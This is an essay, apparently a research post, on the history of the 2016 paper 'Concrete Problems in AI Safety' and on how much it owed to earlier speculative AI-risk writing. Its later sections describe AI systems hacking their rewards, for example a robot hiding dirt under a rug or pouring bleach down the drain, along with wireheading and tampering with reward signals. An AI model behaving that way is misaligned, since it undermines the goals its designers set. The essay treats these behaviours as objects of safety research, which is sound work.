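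In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 26 January 2026, Amodei warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both a belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He thought that some of the least sensible voices rose to prominence when worries about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. In his view, they used off-putting language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was inevitable, and that the issue became culturally polarised.

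This is close to the poisoned-well account, and Amodei was a lead author of "Concrete Problems", but he was describing a period long after the paper. His targets were often sensationalist social media accounts, and he added that many people had thought soberly about AI risk for years. The essay shows that he believes bad advocates can damage a cause, but it is no evidence that they damaged his in 2016.

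### How the authors kept their distance

In 2016 Amodei and his co-authors wrote as if association with the speculative writing could hurt them. "Concrete Problems" states that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and argues that such scenarios make discussion speculative and imprecise. It cites two critics of Bostrom on this point, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and Lawrence, whose critique was then little more than a month old. The paper refers mostly to accidents and accident risk. It explains that public discussions often call the work of reducing that risk "AI safety", and puts the phrase in quotation marks even though it is in the paper's own title. It also contrasts the work of the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI with its own "empirical study of practical safety problems".

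Olah was equally careful in his post for Google. He began by saying he believed AI would be "overwhelmingly useful and beneficial", before complaining that earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative. He called the five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems, and said the machine learning community had already thought quite a bit about most of them. A reader who considered Bostrom a crank would have found little to object to in the post.

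Sociologists call it boundary work when scientists in an established field mark a nearby group as outside proper science, as they have done with enthusiasts for cryonics and nanotechnology. The boundary here was less firm than the wording suggests. The authors kept their distance from the speculative writers in public, but they cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Bostrom's book as sources of concern about powerful AI. They also took advice from people close to those writers, thanking Krueger in their acknowledgements for detailed feedback, and Karnofsky and Dewey for helpful discussions.

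Amodei and Olah, two of the paper's authors, went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, and they later discussed their reasons for the paper in *Building Anthropic*, the company's filmed conversation among its founders. Amodei said that people usually talked about AI safety in an "abstruse, abstract way", and that connecting it to the machine learning of the time was "almost a strange idea". Another founder described the paper as almost "a kind of political project". Because many people did not take safety seriously, the aim was to list problems that researchers agreed were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to recruit credible authors from different institutions. This founder spent a long time talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

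The speaker is almost certainly Olah. An automatic transcript of Anthropic's film gives more than one person the same label, so it can't confirm this, but Amodei had just said that "Chris knows the story", and Olah was the only other Anthropic founder who co-wrote the paper.

The twenty conversations are the best evidence that launching the agenda took extra effort. The agenda's quality may also have suffered. The same speaker thought the paper had not held up well as a list of problems, and valued it instead as a "consensus-building exercise". If the authors chose problems partly because colleagues would accept them, the need for respectability may have shaped the agenda as well as slowed it.

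It's less clear that the speculative writing created this need for allies inside the company. The founder said that people didn't take safety seriously, but didn't blame Yudkowsky or Bostrom. A Google paper about how AI systems might cause harm could well have needed internal allies even if nobody had heard of the paperclip maximizer.

Apart from any disrepute, the speculative writing may have discouraged some capable engineers by giving them, or their advisers, the wrong idea of what safety work involved. In another recollection from the film, one founder, who had worked at start-ups and was not strong in mathematics, wanted to help with AI safety in 2016 and asked for advice. Some advisers replied that this would require being "super good at decision theory", and others that no dramatic form of AI was likely. People at OpenAI then said that engineering would help, and the founder joined.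 Decision theory was central to the speculative writing but not to "Concrete Problems".

### The AI winter

The main reply to the poisoned-well claim comes from a founder in the same film, probably Jared Kaplan judging by the details, who had come from physics and remembered discussing "Concrete Problems" with Amodei at the time. He had the impression that AI researchers were "psychologically damaged by the AI winter", a period when academics and funders lose confidence in the field after it has promised too much. He thought it had left them feeling that ambitious ideas were forbidden. To care about safety, one first has to believe that AI could become very powerful. If researchers could not respectably believe that, safety was disreputable too, regardless of what Yudkowsky had written.

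Amodei agreed that in 2014 there were "some things you couldn't say". He saw this as part of a wider aversion to risk in academia, which industrial AI laboratories had copied, and thought it lasted until about 2022.

This could be hindsight from people who had since achieved their ambitions, but Conitzer gave much the same explanation in 2016. Early AI programs produced impressive results on toy examples and then failed on larger ones. The field got a bad reputation and lost funding, and the cycle later repeated. Many in machine learning no longer wanted to be called AI researchers. In Conitzer's account, researchers came to avoid at all costs anything others might see as unsubstantiated hype. They also had a technical reason for doubt. Programs had beaten human champions at chess with special-purpose methods that solved few other problems, so researchers had become used to thinking that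 the hard problems lay elsewhere.

Science fiction may share the blame, since its films would have existed without the speculative writing. Conitzer wrote that he and his colleagues were frustrated to see a picture from *The Terminator* on every other news article about AI. Bostrom (2015), on the other side of the argument, complained in *A Difficult Topic* that people fitted new ideas to familiar clichés and felt they had to discuss novels and films whenever the future of machine intelligence came up.

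Timing is one kind of evidence that could help separate the effects of the AI winter from those of the writing. If the winter was responsible, researchers should have been just as reluctant to discuss powerful AI in the 1990s, before most of the speculative writing existed. Their reluctance should also have faded as AI became powerful, even though the old texts remained available. Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which fits the second prediction. This favours the winter explanation, but not decisively, because progress in AI could have repaired the field's bad reputation whatever had caused it.

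Comparing the responses to different speakers would be more revealing. If the winter caused the resistance, Russell should have met nearly as much of it as Bostrom when he made the same argument. If the earlier advocates caused it, Russell should have had an easier time with researchers who had never heard of them. The reactions in Phoenix fit both explanations. The complaint that Bostrom did not deserve credibility was about the speaker, but Dietterich could have asked anyone who made the claim for an experiment.

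The most direct evidence would come from comparing similar researchers who differed in their exposure to the speculative writing. Kaufman met both kinds in 2017 but did not report whether those who had never heard of the effort were more open to working on safety. If they were equally uninterested, the writing would look much less important.

The two causes may have worked together. The AI winters had made researchers sensitive to hype, and the speculative writers then offered them confident arguments about superhuman machines without data to support them. Conitzer's account of Phoenix suggests this combination. In that case there is no sensible way to divide the blame, because neither cause would have done as much harm alone. But the main winters were over by 2000, while the writers could still choose their tone. The winters therefore do not fully excuse them, since careless writing does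 more harm when researchers are already afraid of looking foolish.

### Distance as an advantage

"Concrete Problems" may even have benefited from keeping its distance from the speculative writers. The "middle space" that Amodei claimed for the paper looked moderate only beside less moderate work such as Bostrom's book, which nearly every reader in 2016 could recognise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, has accused Amodei of exploiting this kind of contrast in a more recent essay. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complained that the essay was an attempt to look like "a sensible middle ground" while striking down anyone who spoke too plainly. If the same thing happened in 2016, the agenda benefited from speculative writing that was easy to disagree with.

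Authors would distance their papers from the earlier writing in much the same way whether they wanted to escape a bad reputation or benefit from the contrast, so those sentences can't show which account is right. The canvassing at Google Brain is better evidence. If colleagues had welcomed a sober safety paper simply because it was not *Superintelligence*, its authors would hardly have needed to win them over one by one. On balance, this suggests that association with the topic was a burden, although the contrast may have made some of those conversations easier.

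The early writing probably did not delay "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" by much. Amodei was at Google by 2015 and the paper appeared in June 2016, so building support there more likely took months than years. The writing could have set the field back several years only if it prevented agendas that somebody might otherwise have written in 2010 or 2013.

Amodei's delay in publishing a technical agenda seems to be weak evidence that the speculative writing held researchers back. He had developed objections to MIRI's case by October 2013 but published his agenda only in 2016, and he remembered 2014 as a time when one could not say certain things. In 2013, however, he was a biophysicist who had never worked in an AI laboratory, so he was hardly in a position to tell machine learning researchers what to study. When he later explained why people had kept quiet, he blamed academia's caution and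 did not mention Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

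## Whether the agenda would have appeared anyway

The best argument that the agenda would have appeared anyway starts with large companies, which by 2016 relied on neural networks that sometimes failed in ways nobody had expected. Sooner or later, someone would have written down what was going wrong.

### Failures at Baidu and Google

Amodei's account of his own motives is good evidence for this. In the interview that Conn published in August 2016, he said that a speech recogniser trained on American speakers with no strong accent or background noise does very well on similar recordings and terribly on accented or noisy ones. Then, at Google, he saw the company's photo software label pictures of Black people as gorillas. Amodei blamed both the classifier and its training data, which had included white people and monkeys but, he said, nobody with a different skin colour. He thought the software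 should have detected that the picture was unlike its training data and made a more cautious prediction. The 2016 paper calls this problem distributional shift, and he could explain it entirely with a consumer product.

His third reason was reinforcement learning, which engineers were starting to use in robots and self-driving cars. A program that controls physical things can do more damage than one that labels pictures, though Amodei expected most of the accidents to be mundane. He also mentioned Google's use of reinforcement learning to manage power in its data centres. Google announced this in July 2016, a month after the paper, so that example can't have prompted the paper, but the trend was already clear.

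Companies also had commercial reasons to care about safety. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Stuart Russell imagined a household robot that finds no food in the fridge and puts the cat in the oven for the children's dinner. He thought one or two such incidents would stop people from buying the robots. Amodei made a similar point in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Kaufman's notes on their discussion. He wanted safety research to be worth doing as machine learning even for someone who gave no thought to the long term. His team had just trained systems by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred, a method that helps when a programmer can recognize a good result but can't write a formula for it.

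Progress in the field made all this more pressing. Burden dates the deep learning revolution to 2012, when better hardware let researchers scale up a decades-old method. The computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years until 2010, then about every six months until around 2015. Neural networks learned to recognise images and play Atari games. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go. Russell notes in *Human Compatible* that some experts had not expected such victories until 2097, if ever. AlphaGo's win came only three months before "Concrete Problems", so it probably helped the paper's reception more than it shaped its contents.

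### Russell and the AAAI panel

If the independence claim is right, people inside AI should have been coming to the subject on their own. Russell is the best candidate. As a new professor at Berkeley, he read David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and none of them has thought about it. Russell felt that the leaders of AI should be asked a similar question, and the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, first published in 1995, closes with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Yudkowsky founded his institute five years later.

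That section mentioned good and bad outcomes but drew no firm conclusion. Russell became convinced only by 2013 that this might be the most important question facing humanity. That November, he tried out his ideas on a mostly retired audience at a south London art museum. He committed himself publicly in April 2014, in an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Bostrom's book came out a few months later.

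Russell also had a technical idea of his own, which came to him in 2014, according to *AI and Uncertainty*. He concluded that a machine should never be certain what people want, because only an uncertain machine has a reason to keep learning from them.

But Russell's route was not entirely separate from the speculative writing. He told Quanta Magazine that "the community has gradually refined its arguments" over the previous few years. The argument he found most convincing concerned a machine that is extremely good at pursuing a slightly wrong goal, and he illustrated it with Bostrom's paperclips. He was on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk by February 2014, according to the heading of GiveWell's *Stuart Russell, Professor of Computer Science and Smith-Zadeh Professor in Engineering* (2014). The outsiders' arguments, the progress of deep learning, or both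 could have turned an open question in 1995 into a conviction in 2013. His textbook shows that someone in the mainstream would have raised the question without Yudkowsky, but not that he would have reached the same answer by the same year.

The second route went through the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific association. Its president, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel in 2008 to study the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists as participants both Dietterich, who later signed the open letter, and Etzioni and Ng, who later became well-known sceptics about the long-term danger.

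Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that the panel doubted there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. The panel wanted to reassure the public and turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Yet its members agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, "to minimize unexpected outcomes". This is close to the 2016 paper's idea of preventing accidents, and it came seven years earlier from people who mostly rejected the speculative case. Some of them also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion better, so that researchers could judge how likely it was.

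The panel led to a century-long programme at Stanford. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, says he proposed it early that year, with a major report every five years, and Stanford accepted in June. The proposed topics included how to make autonomous systems behave properly in situations nobody had foreseen, and whether a system could recognise that it didn't know enough to act and ask a person for help. Both questions resemble problems in "Concrete Problems", which appeared two years later. But Horvitz expected answers from theorem proving, decision theory and program verification, so an agenda that grew out of this programme might have involved much less machine learning.

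The panel was also partly a reaction to outsiders. In the terms of reference, AAAI cited "anxieties about AI in the public and scientific realms", and the interim report mentions *The Singularity Is Near*, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil was an optimist, so the panel might well have met even if nobody had been writing about catastrophe.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency. Warnings of risk "came from outside AI" and seemed alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, he said, because of progress in getting machines to see and hear. He didn't credit the people who had given the warnings, but one of the remedies on his slides is "Friendly AI by design", with Russell's name beside it. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term, from 2001. Selman may not have known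 this, and his slide is a small example of how the early writing could influence researchers who thought they had ignored it.

### Discoveries that happen more than once

One general reason to expect that someone else would have written the agenda is that scientists working separately often make the same discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases. Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries seem to become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a social need or developments within the science have drawn a fair number of investigators to the problem.

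Merton went further and treated discoveries made by only one person as the exception. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he argued in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". His reasoning, as John Hedley Brooke explains in the London Review of Books, was that scientists care so much about priority because they know somebody else may be close behind. On this view, someone else would have made Darwin's discovery if he had not, and a discovery has a single author only because others gave up when they heard they were too late.

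The first of Merton's conditions clearly held for AI safety by 2016. Researchers had capable neural networks, simulated environments for experiments, and a scattered literature on several of the problems. People disagree about the second condition, which concerns attention. The failures that Amodei saw might have drawn enough researchers to the subject by themselves. But the speculative writing might have drawn them instead, in which case Merton's theory would explain how the writing had its effect, not show that it was unnecessary.

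Merton's theory is also vague about dates. Some of the rediscoveries he counted came years after the original, and the groundwork claim is about a delay of a few years. An agenda also differs somewhat from a discovery. Amodei and his colleagues mostly collected known problems, and another group might have collected different ones, or published them as separate papers on reliability that nobody thought of as one subject.

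Merton complained that the idea of multiple discovery had itself stayed in "a static condition", although people had noticed such discoveries repeatedly since Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier. Each new observer made the same point, and hardly anyone built on it. People might likewise have repeated the AAAI panel's call for research on unexpected outcomes without doing much of that research.

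### Why brittle systems had not produced an agenda already

The main objection to the independence claim is that if failures were enough to produce an agenda, someone should have written one sooner. Machine learning systems had always been brittle, and their makers usually fixed the fault at hand and moved on. Much of the scattered safety literature that Amodei had found was also quite old.

Amodei later explained why researchers might neglect safety even when it was useful. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Kaufman asks why anyone needs altruistic reasons to work on safety, given that industry also wants systems that do what people intend. Amodei answers that research on safety and transparency has short-run benefits but larger long-run ones, so companies tend to invest too little in it. He adds that there are more promising directions than researchers, so much depends on what individuals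 find interesting. The field had mostly worked on making predictions and choosing actions, because many hard problems, such as winning at Go, have goals that are easy to state. Researchers could therefore make progress for years without thinking much about goals.

Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and questioned Amodei in the 2016 interview, remembered a simpler obstacle from his time as an engineer. When he raised the social effects of their work, his colleagues listened politely and told him to get back to work. They thought dealing with those effects was somebody else's job, though they didn't disagree with him.

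The speculative writing may still have mattered under these explanations, since it could change what a researcher found interesting. Amodei had reasons to stress that the subject was neglected, because he was recruiting people to work on it, but the record before 2016 supports him. Even the AAAI panel, which included leading researchers and made an explicit recommendation, did not produce a list of problems that a machine learning student could start on.

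A defender of the independence claim can reply that most of those years shouldn't count. In his slides, Selman says that Stanley, a robot car from 2005, drove around "blind". A system that can barely perceive its surroundings is unlikely to be given much responsibility, and its failures mainly affect its designers. Neural networks became good enough for wide use only around 2012. Amodei thought the old literature needed updating because of advances in the previous three or four years. Counting from 2012, the agenda took four years to appear, which is not obviously slow for a field that was also learning how its new tools worked.

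The objection is convincing against the idea that brittleness alone would have been enough to produce the agenda, but much less so against the idea that brittleness in powerful, widely used systems would have been. Defenders of the independence claim also have to explain why at least three of the six people who wrote the agenda had ties to MIRI, when hundreds of engineers at Baidu and Google could see the same failures as Amodei. Perhaps nobody else was going to write it, or perhaps others would have done so a little later and the people who already cared about the subject got there first.

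### Back-up causes

Suppose a neighbour posts your letter on Monday, and your sister would have posted it on Wednesday if he had forgotten. The neighbour caused the letter to arrive, but without him it would have arrived only two days later. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces the result before a back-up cause can.

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis explained causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise. To allow for cases where the result would have happened anyway, he held that a cause can work through a chain in which each step depends on the one before. The early writing may have been a cause of this kind. Yudkowsky's arguments may have sharpened Steinhardt's interest in safety, and that interest may have helped to produce the paper, even if Russell or Horvitz would otherwise have inspired something similar. A researcher could then be right that the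 writing set him on his path, even if the independence claim is also right.

The groundwork claim depends on how long the back-up would have taken. Russell is the most plausible one, since he had the standing, the interest and an idea to work on. Other efforts were narrower. A US Air Force programme on testing and verifying autonomous systems, for example, was expected to concentrate on the next generation of military craft and weapons, according to notes of Russell's February 2014 conversation with GiveWell (Open Philanthropy, 2014).

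If Russell owed part of his conviction to the same outsiders as Amodei, then without them Amodei would have been less likely to develop the agenda, and Russell less likely to develop it in his place. Such shared influences are easy to overlook when listing all the people who might have stepped in.

The harm might also have happened anyway. The 2003 recruitment page may have put off the researcher who complained to Kaufman, but without it, *The Terminator* or the memory of the AI winters might have done the same a year later.

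### Four alternative histories

Lewis also proposed choosing an alternative history by considering the possible worlds most like ours in which the supposed change has happened. Roughly, we keep history as it was until shortly before the change, make the change as small as possible, and let events follow from there. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed more practical tests in a 1996 book on counterfactuals in world politics. A good counterfactual states clearly what is different and what is supposed to follow. It changes few known facts, and its assumptions are consistent with one another and with established theory and statistics. Ideally, it also implies something we can check in the real world.

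Complete silence about AI risk between 2000 and 2014 is a poor counterfactual because it alters too many facts. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Omohundro and others would have had to write about something else, and Bostrom was already making one of the central points in 1998. Older texts would also remain. Burden notes that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 of the "physical extinction of the human race". But Amodei and Steinhardt would not have argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Christiano would not have worked on MIRI's mathematics. Musk might not have funded safety research. About 300 groups had applied for that funding by the end of March 2015, according to Quanta Magazine, which suggests that plenty of researchers were willing to do such work but had been waiting for someone to fund it. With no early writing on AI risk, an agenda seems more likely to have appeared a few years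 after 2016 than in that year, and it might have looked more like Horvitz's list than Amodei's.

If the same ideas had appeared only in academic form, with journal articles and *Superintelligence* but no blogs, fan fiction or recruitment page, critics would have had less to ridicule. Karnofsky, whom Bostrom's version helped to persuade, might have changed his mind at about the same time. But academic papers had few readers. Omohundro presented his argument at a conference in 2008, and mainstream computer scientists paid little attention to the subject until 2015. The blogs brought in young people who had not yet chosen a career, and these are the recruits the field would most likely have missed without them. Whether the agenda would have appeared earlier or later depends on how many of its authors and supporters came through the blogs, and nobody knows whether most of them did.

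In a third possible history, the ideas first appeared after 2014. The writers could then have pointed to systems that worked, and researchers already surprised by deep learning might have listened more patiently. But people would have had less time to absorb the argument, which took Karnofsky nine years. Someone who first read it in 2015 would probably not have been writing a research agenda within a year, unless the failures at Baidu and Google had been motive enough. This comparison therefore raises the question of whether it was worth making the case before there was any evidence.

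The smallest change is to keep all the writing but remove its attacks on academics. Yudkowsky would not have compared the hopes for neural networks with alchemy, or called a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". Nearly everything that helped would have survived, except perhaps the enthusiasm of readers who enjoyed the combative tone. But politeness would not have answered every objection. Amodei told Baum that the doubts of people like Etzioni came largely from vagueness, since nobody could tell them how to work on the problem, and a politer Yudkowsky would have been just as vague. Etzioni then praised the team behind the 2016 paper as "the right people asking the right questions". Politeness also could not have made neural networks work before 2012, or brought Amodei into AI before about 2014. It therefore seems more plausible that the agenda would have appeared months earlier than years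 earlier.

People who argue about the early writing often switch between these imagined histories without noticing. Gwern defended Yudkowsky by imagining the field without him, which is close to imagining that nobody wrote about AI risk early on. People who complain about Yudkowsky's tone are comparing him with a hypothetical better advocate.

### Two years gained and one year lost

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that under silence the agenda would have come out in 2018, and that a better-received version of the same writing would have produced it in 2015. The actual date was 2016. The years that the actual writing gained are then the date in the alternative history minus 2016:

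- compared with silence: 2018 − 2016 = 2 years gained
- compared with the better-received version: 2015 − 2016 = −1, or 1 year lost

Both results are correct, and a defender and a critic of the writing could agree on every number. The actual writing brought the agenda forward by two years, one less than the better-received version would have.

The example depends on when the agenda would have appeared without the early speculative writing. If Russell or someone at Google would have produced a similar agenda by the end of 2016, the writing brought it forward by only a few months rather than two years, and so did almost no good. A better-received version would still have led to the agenda a year earlier than the actual writing did.

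## Where the five problems in the 2016 paper came from

If the groundwork claim is right, the speculative writing may have supplied research problems as well as recruits and money. If it did, some of the five problems in "Concrete Problems" should closely resemble earlier speculative work, and the paper should cite that work.

Amodei and colleagues listed 170 references. A reasonable rule is to count a reference as speculative if it is about the safety of superhuman or general AI and was written by Bostrom, Yudkowsky, staff of the Future of Humanity Institute or MIRI, or the researchers around the conferences on artificial general intelligence, where Omohundro had spoken. Twenty references, or 12%, meet both conditions. Nine date from 2014 or earlier. The other eleven came out in 2015 or 2016, some only weeks before the paper, so they are unlikely to have inspired it. The rule leaves out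 six borderline references: two collections of informal writing by the paper's own authors, two documents from the Future of Life Institute, and two papers from Berkeley, where Russell works. Including them would raise the total to 26, or 15%.

These percentages differ greatly from problem to problem. Distributional shift alone accounts for 63 references, none of them speculative. Ten of the twenty speculative references appear only in the introduction or in a survey of related efforts near the end. The other ten concern side effects or reward hacking.

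### Side effects

A designer can penalise the cleaning robot for knocking over a vase, but can't list everything else it might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the world. In the simplest version, the robot maximises

task reward − λ × d(present state, starting state)

where d measures how different the two states are and λ sets how much the difference matters. This robot would resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better version compares the present state with the one the world would have reached if the robot had stayed passive:

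task reward − λ × d(present state, state if the robot had stayed passive)

Staying passive is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The result also depends on how the designer measures distance, since a spinning fan could count as an unchanging part of the room or as constant change.

Amodei and colleagues cited a 2012 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute as an earlier, informal discussion of this problem. In the post, *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, Armstrong begins with a paperclip maximiser that has gone out of control and asks for a way to make an AI prefer to have little effect on the world. He thanked Paul Christiano for his help. Christiano, one of the 2016 paper's six authors, had therefore worked on the idea with a member of the speculative tradition four years before the paper.

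Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, dated 2015, developed the idea for machines powerful enough to make almost any simple goal dangerous. They summarised the world in a few key features and compared how those features would probably turn out if the machine acted with how they would if it did nothing. This is nearly the same as the penalty that uses a passive robot for comparison. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, pointed out a flaw in it. A machine that has to build a house with little impact might stop the owner from moving in, because living there would also change the world.

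The paper's other references on side effects mostly supplied tools. Control theory had methods for staying within reach of a safe state. Information theory had a measure called empowerment, the amount of control an agent has over its surroundings. A designer might try to limit an agent's empowerment, but it measures how precise the control is rather than how much it matters, so a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as a single bit.

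The most similar problem in mainstream AI was the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. It is the problem of efficiently specifying what an action leaves unchanged. Amodei and colleagues said in a footnote that it seemed "intuitively" related. But the frame problem is about describing the world, and a robot could describe a broken vase perfectly without having any reason to avoid breaking one.

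The general form of this problem probably came from speculative writers. They had a stronger reason than engineers to want a general solution, because they imagined a machine whose designers couldn't foresee or repair all the damage. Engineers would surely have noticed broken vases without reading Armstrong, but they would probably have treated each one as a fault in a particular robot, an approach the paper had to argue against.

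### Reward hacking

A designer may want a machine to maximise some true reward R but only be able to write down an approximation, R̂. The machine chooses whatever gives the highest expected R̂, even where R̂ and R diverge. For example, a cleaning robot might normally use more bleach when it cleans more. If its designer rewards it for using bleach, it can earn a high reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

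Amodei and colleagues introduced reward hacking as "a generalization of the wireheading problem". In wireheading, an agent takes control of its own reward signal, as if a person could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brain. Eight of the 26 references in this part of the paper are to speculative work, the largest share for any of the five problems. The eight include work by Hibbard, who had objected to Yudkowsky's 2006 draft, so the speculative tradition was not Yudkowsky's alone.

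The paper's suggested experiment also came from this literature. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", which lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be earning reward. Amodei and colleagues proposed more realistic versions, such as a simulated world where an agent could bend the light reaching its sensors.

MIRI's 2014 agenda contained a similar worry. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that an agent very good at maximising reward through its observations would tend to seize control of the observations instead of changing the world as its designers intended. Both agendas use an example that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002, in which an evolutionary algorithm set to design an oscillator produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.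 The shared example doesn't establish that one agenda borrowed from the other, because both sets of authors could have read the original report.

The paper also drew substantially on machine learning and economics. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target, comes from economics. Research on online advertising had described a feedback loop in which an algorithm shows popular advertisements in larger type, so more people click on them and the algorithm makes them larger still. Research on neural networks had found inputs that fool a trained classifier, and a learned reward function might have the same weakness. Reinforcement learning agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games.

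Machine learning researchers therefore had their own reasons to write about reward hacking by 2016. The speculative tradition contributed the idea that a machine might tamper with the reward mechanism itself, and probably helped the authors see these separate failures as one problem. Without it, researchers might still have written about the failures, but under several names.

### Scalable oversight

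A person might judge a cleaning robot's work well by inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody has time to do this for every training example, so designers use quicker checks, such as whether the floor looks clean. The robot can then pass this check by hiding the dirt under a rug.

Amodei and colleagues turned this into a problem they called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. An agent must maximise its total reward over all episodes (complete attempts at a task), but observes the reward for only a few of them. In one suggested experiment, it balances a pole on a cart while seeing its reward in a random 10% of episodes. It could use the other 90% to learn how its environment works, or learn to predict the missing rewards. A more capable version could ask to see the rewards it would learn most from.

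None of the ten references for this problem is speculative. They include research on learning from incomplete labels, on robots that ask people for ratings, and on systems in which one program delegates tasks to others. Judging by the reference count alone, the problem came entirely from machine learning.

But according to a footnote, the discussion "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of the paper's authors. The essay appeared on the site that hosted *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, whose contents Christiano described as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". A Future of Life Institute grant supported the work. The institute's *Supervising AI Growth* explains that he studied the problem because people may have to supervise machines that understand the world better than they do. That concern comes from the speculative writing, even though he stated the technical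 problem in terms of ordinary reinforcement learning.

Human judgement is expensive, and Amodei and colleagues thought solving the problem would also help reinforcement learning apart from safety. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had published a method for training agents with human feedback in 2009. Machine learning would probably have produced similar techniques without Christiano, but it is less clear that anyone would have included the problem in a list of safety problems in 2016.

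### Safe exploration and distributional shift

A learning system has to try unfamiliar actions in order to find out what they do. A common method makes it choose at random some of the time, which is harmless in a video game but dangerous for a robot helicopter. One form of the safe exploration problem is to learn as well as possible while keeping

P(catastrophe) ≤ δ

where δ is some very small probability. The system doesn't need to know much to do better than chance. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. The cleaning robot should likewise be able to avoid the electrical socket without first trying it.

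"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems. The 17 works it cites on the problem include a comprehensive survey from 2015, a 2012 method for keeping an agent in situations from which it can return, and work from control theory on designing for the worst case. None of them is speculative. Perhaps the speculative writers took little interest in the problem because a superintelligent machine would not need to experiment to learn that putting a wet mop in a socket is dangerous.

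Distributional shift is equally well established. A system learns from data with one distribution, p₀, and then has to work on data with another, p*. The system should often do well on the new data, and should recognise when it is doing badly. The cleaning robot fails at this if it has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap.

Statisticians had a partial solution when only the inputs change. If x is a recording and y is the correct transcript, they assume that

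p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x)

so the same recording still has the same correct transcript, and only the mix of recordings differs. They call this covariate shift. They can then give each training example the weight p*(x) / p₀(x). Suppose, to take invented figures, that 10% of the training recordings are noisy but 50% of recordings in use are. Each noisy recording should then count 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times, and each clear one 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56 times. If the training data contain no noisy recordings at all, there is nothing to reweight. The assumption itself is also untestable without correct transcripts for the new recordings, so the method can fail without anyone noticing.

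The paper's 63 references on distributional shift range from statistics and fault detection to econometrics papers from 1949. The speculative writers described a version of the same problem. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that works well in training but later fails disastrously by covering everything with smiling faces. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a system that learns from examples of happy people and then builds simple mechanical figures that mimic happiness. They wanted the system to notice what its examples had left unclear and ask about it.

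Taylor and colleagues later wrote that this was the same underlying technical challenge as in "Concrete Problems". Amodei and Steinhardt knew Yudkowsky's version from their 2013 conversation, but they hardly needed it, because statisticians had already worked on the problem for years and Amodei encountered it again at Baidu.

### A verdict on each problem

For each problem, the table gives the number of speculative references out of the total in the paper's discussion of that problem. A reference that appears under two problems counts once for each.

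| Problem | Speculative references | Main sources elsewhere | Did the problem depend on the speculative writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 2 of 12 | Control theory, transfer learning, the frame problem | Probably, for its general form; the tools came from elsewhere |
| Reward hacking | 8 of 26 | Goodhart's law, advertising systems, research on fooling classifiers | Partly; engineers had their own examples |
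| Scalable oversight | 0 of 10, plus Christiano's essay | Semi-supervised learning, learning from human ratings | Probably, as a safety problem; much less as a technique |
| Safe exploration | 0 of 17 | Reinforcement learning, robotics, control theory | No sign of it |
| Distributional shift | 0 of 63 | Statistics, econometrics, speech recognition | Very little; both traditions had the problem |

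Safe exploration and distributional shift owed least to the speculative writing, and machine learning researchers had already studied them most. Amodei and colleagues wrote that both had "a sizable body of prior work", while side effects, reward hacking and, to a lesser extent, oversight had less. The speculative writing contributed most to these three problems.

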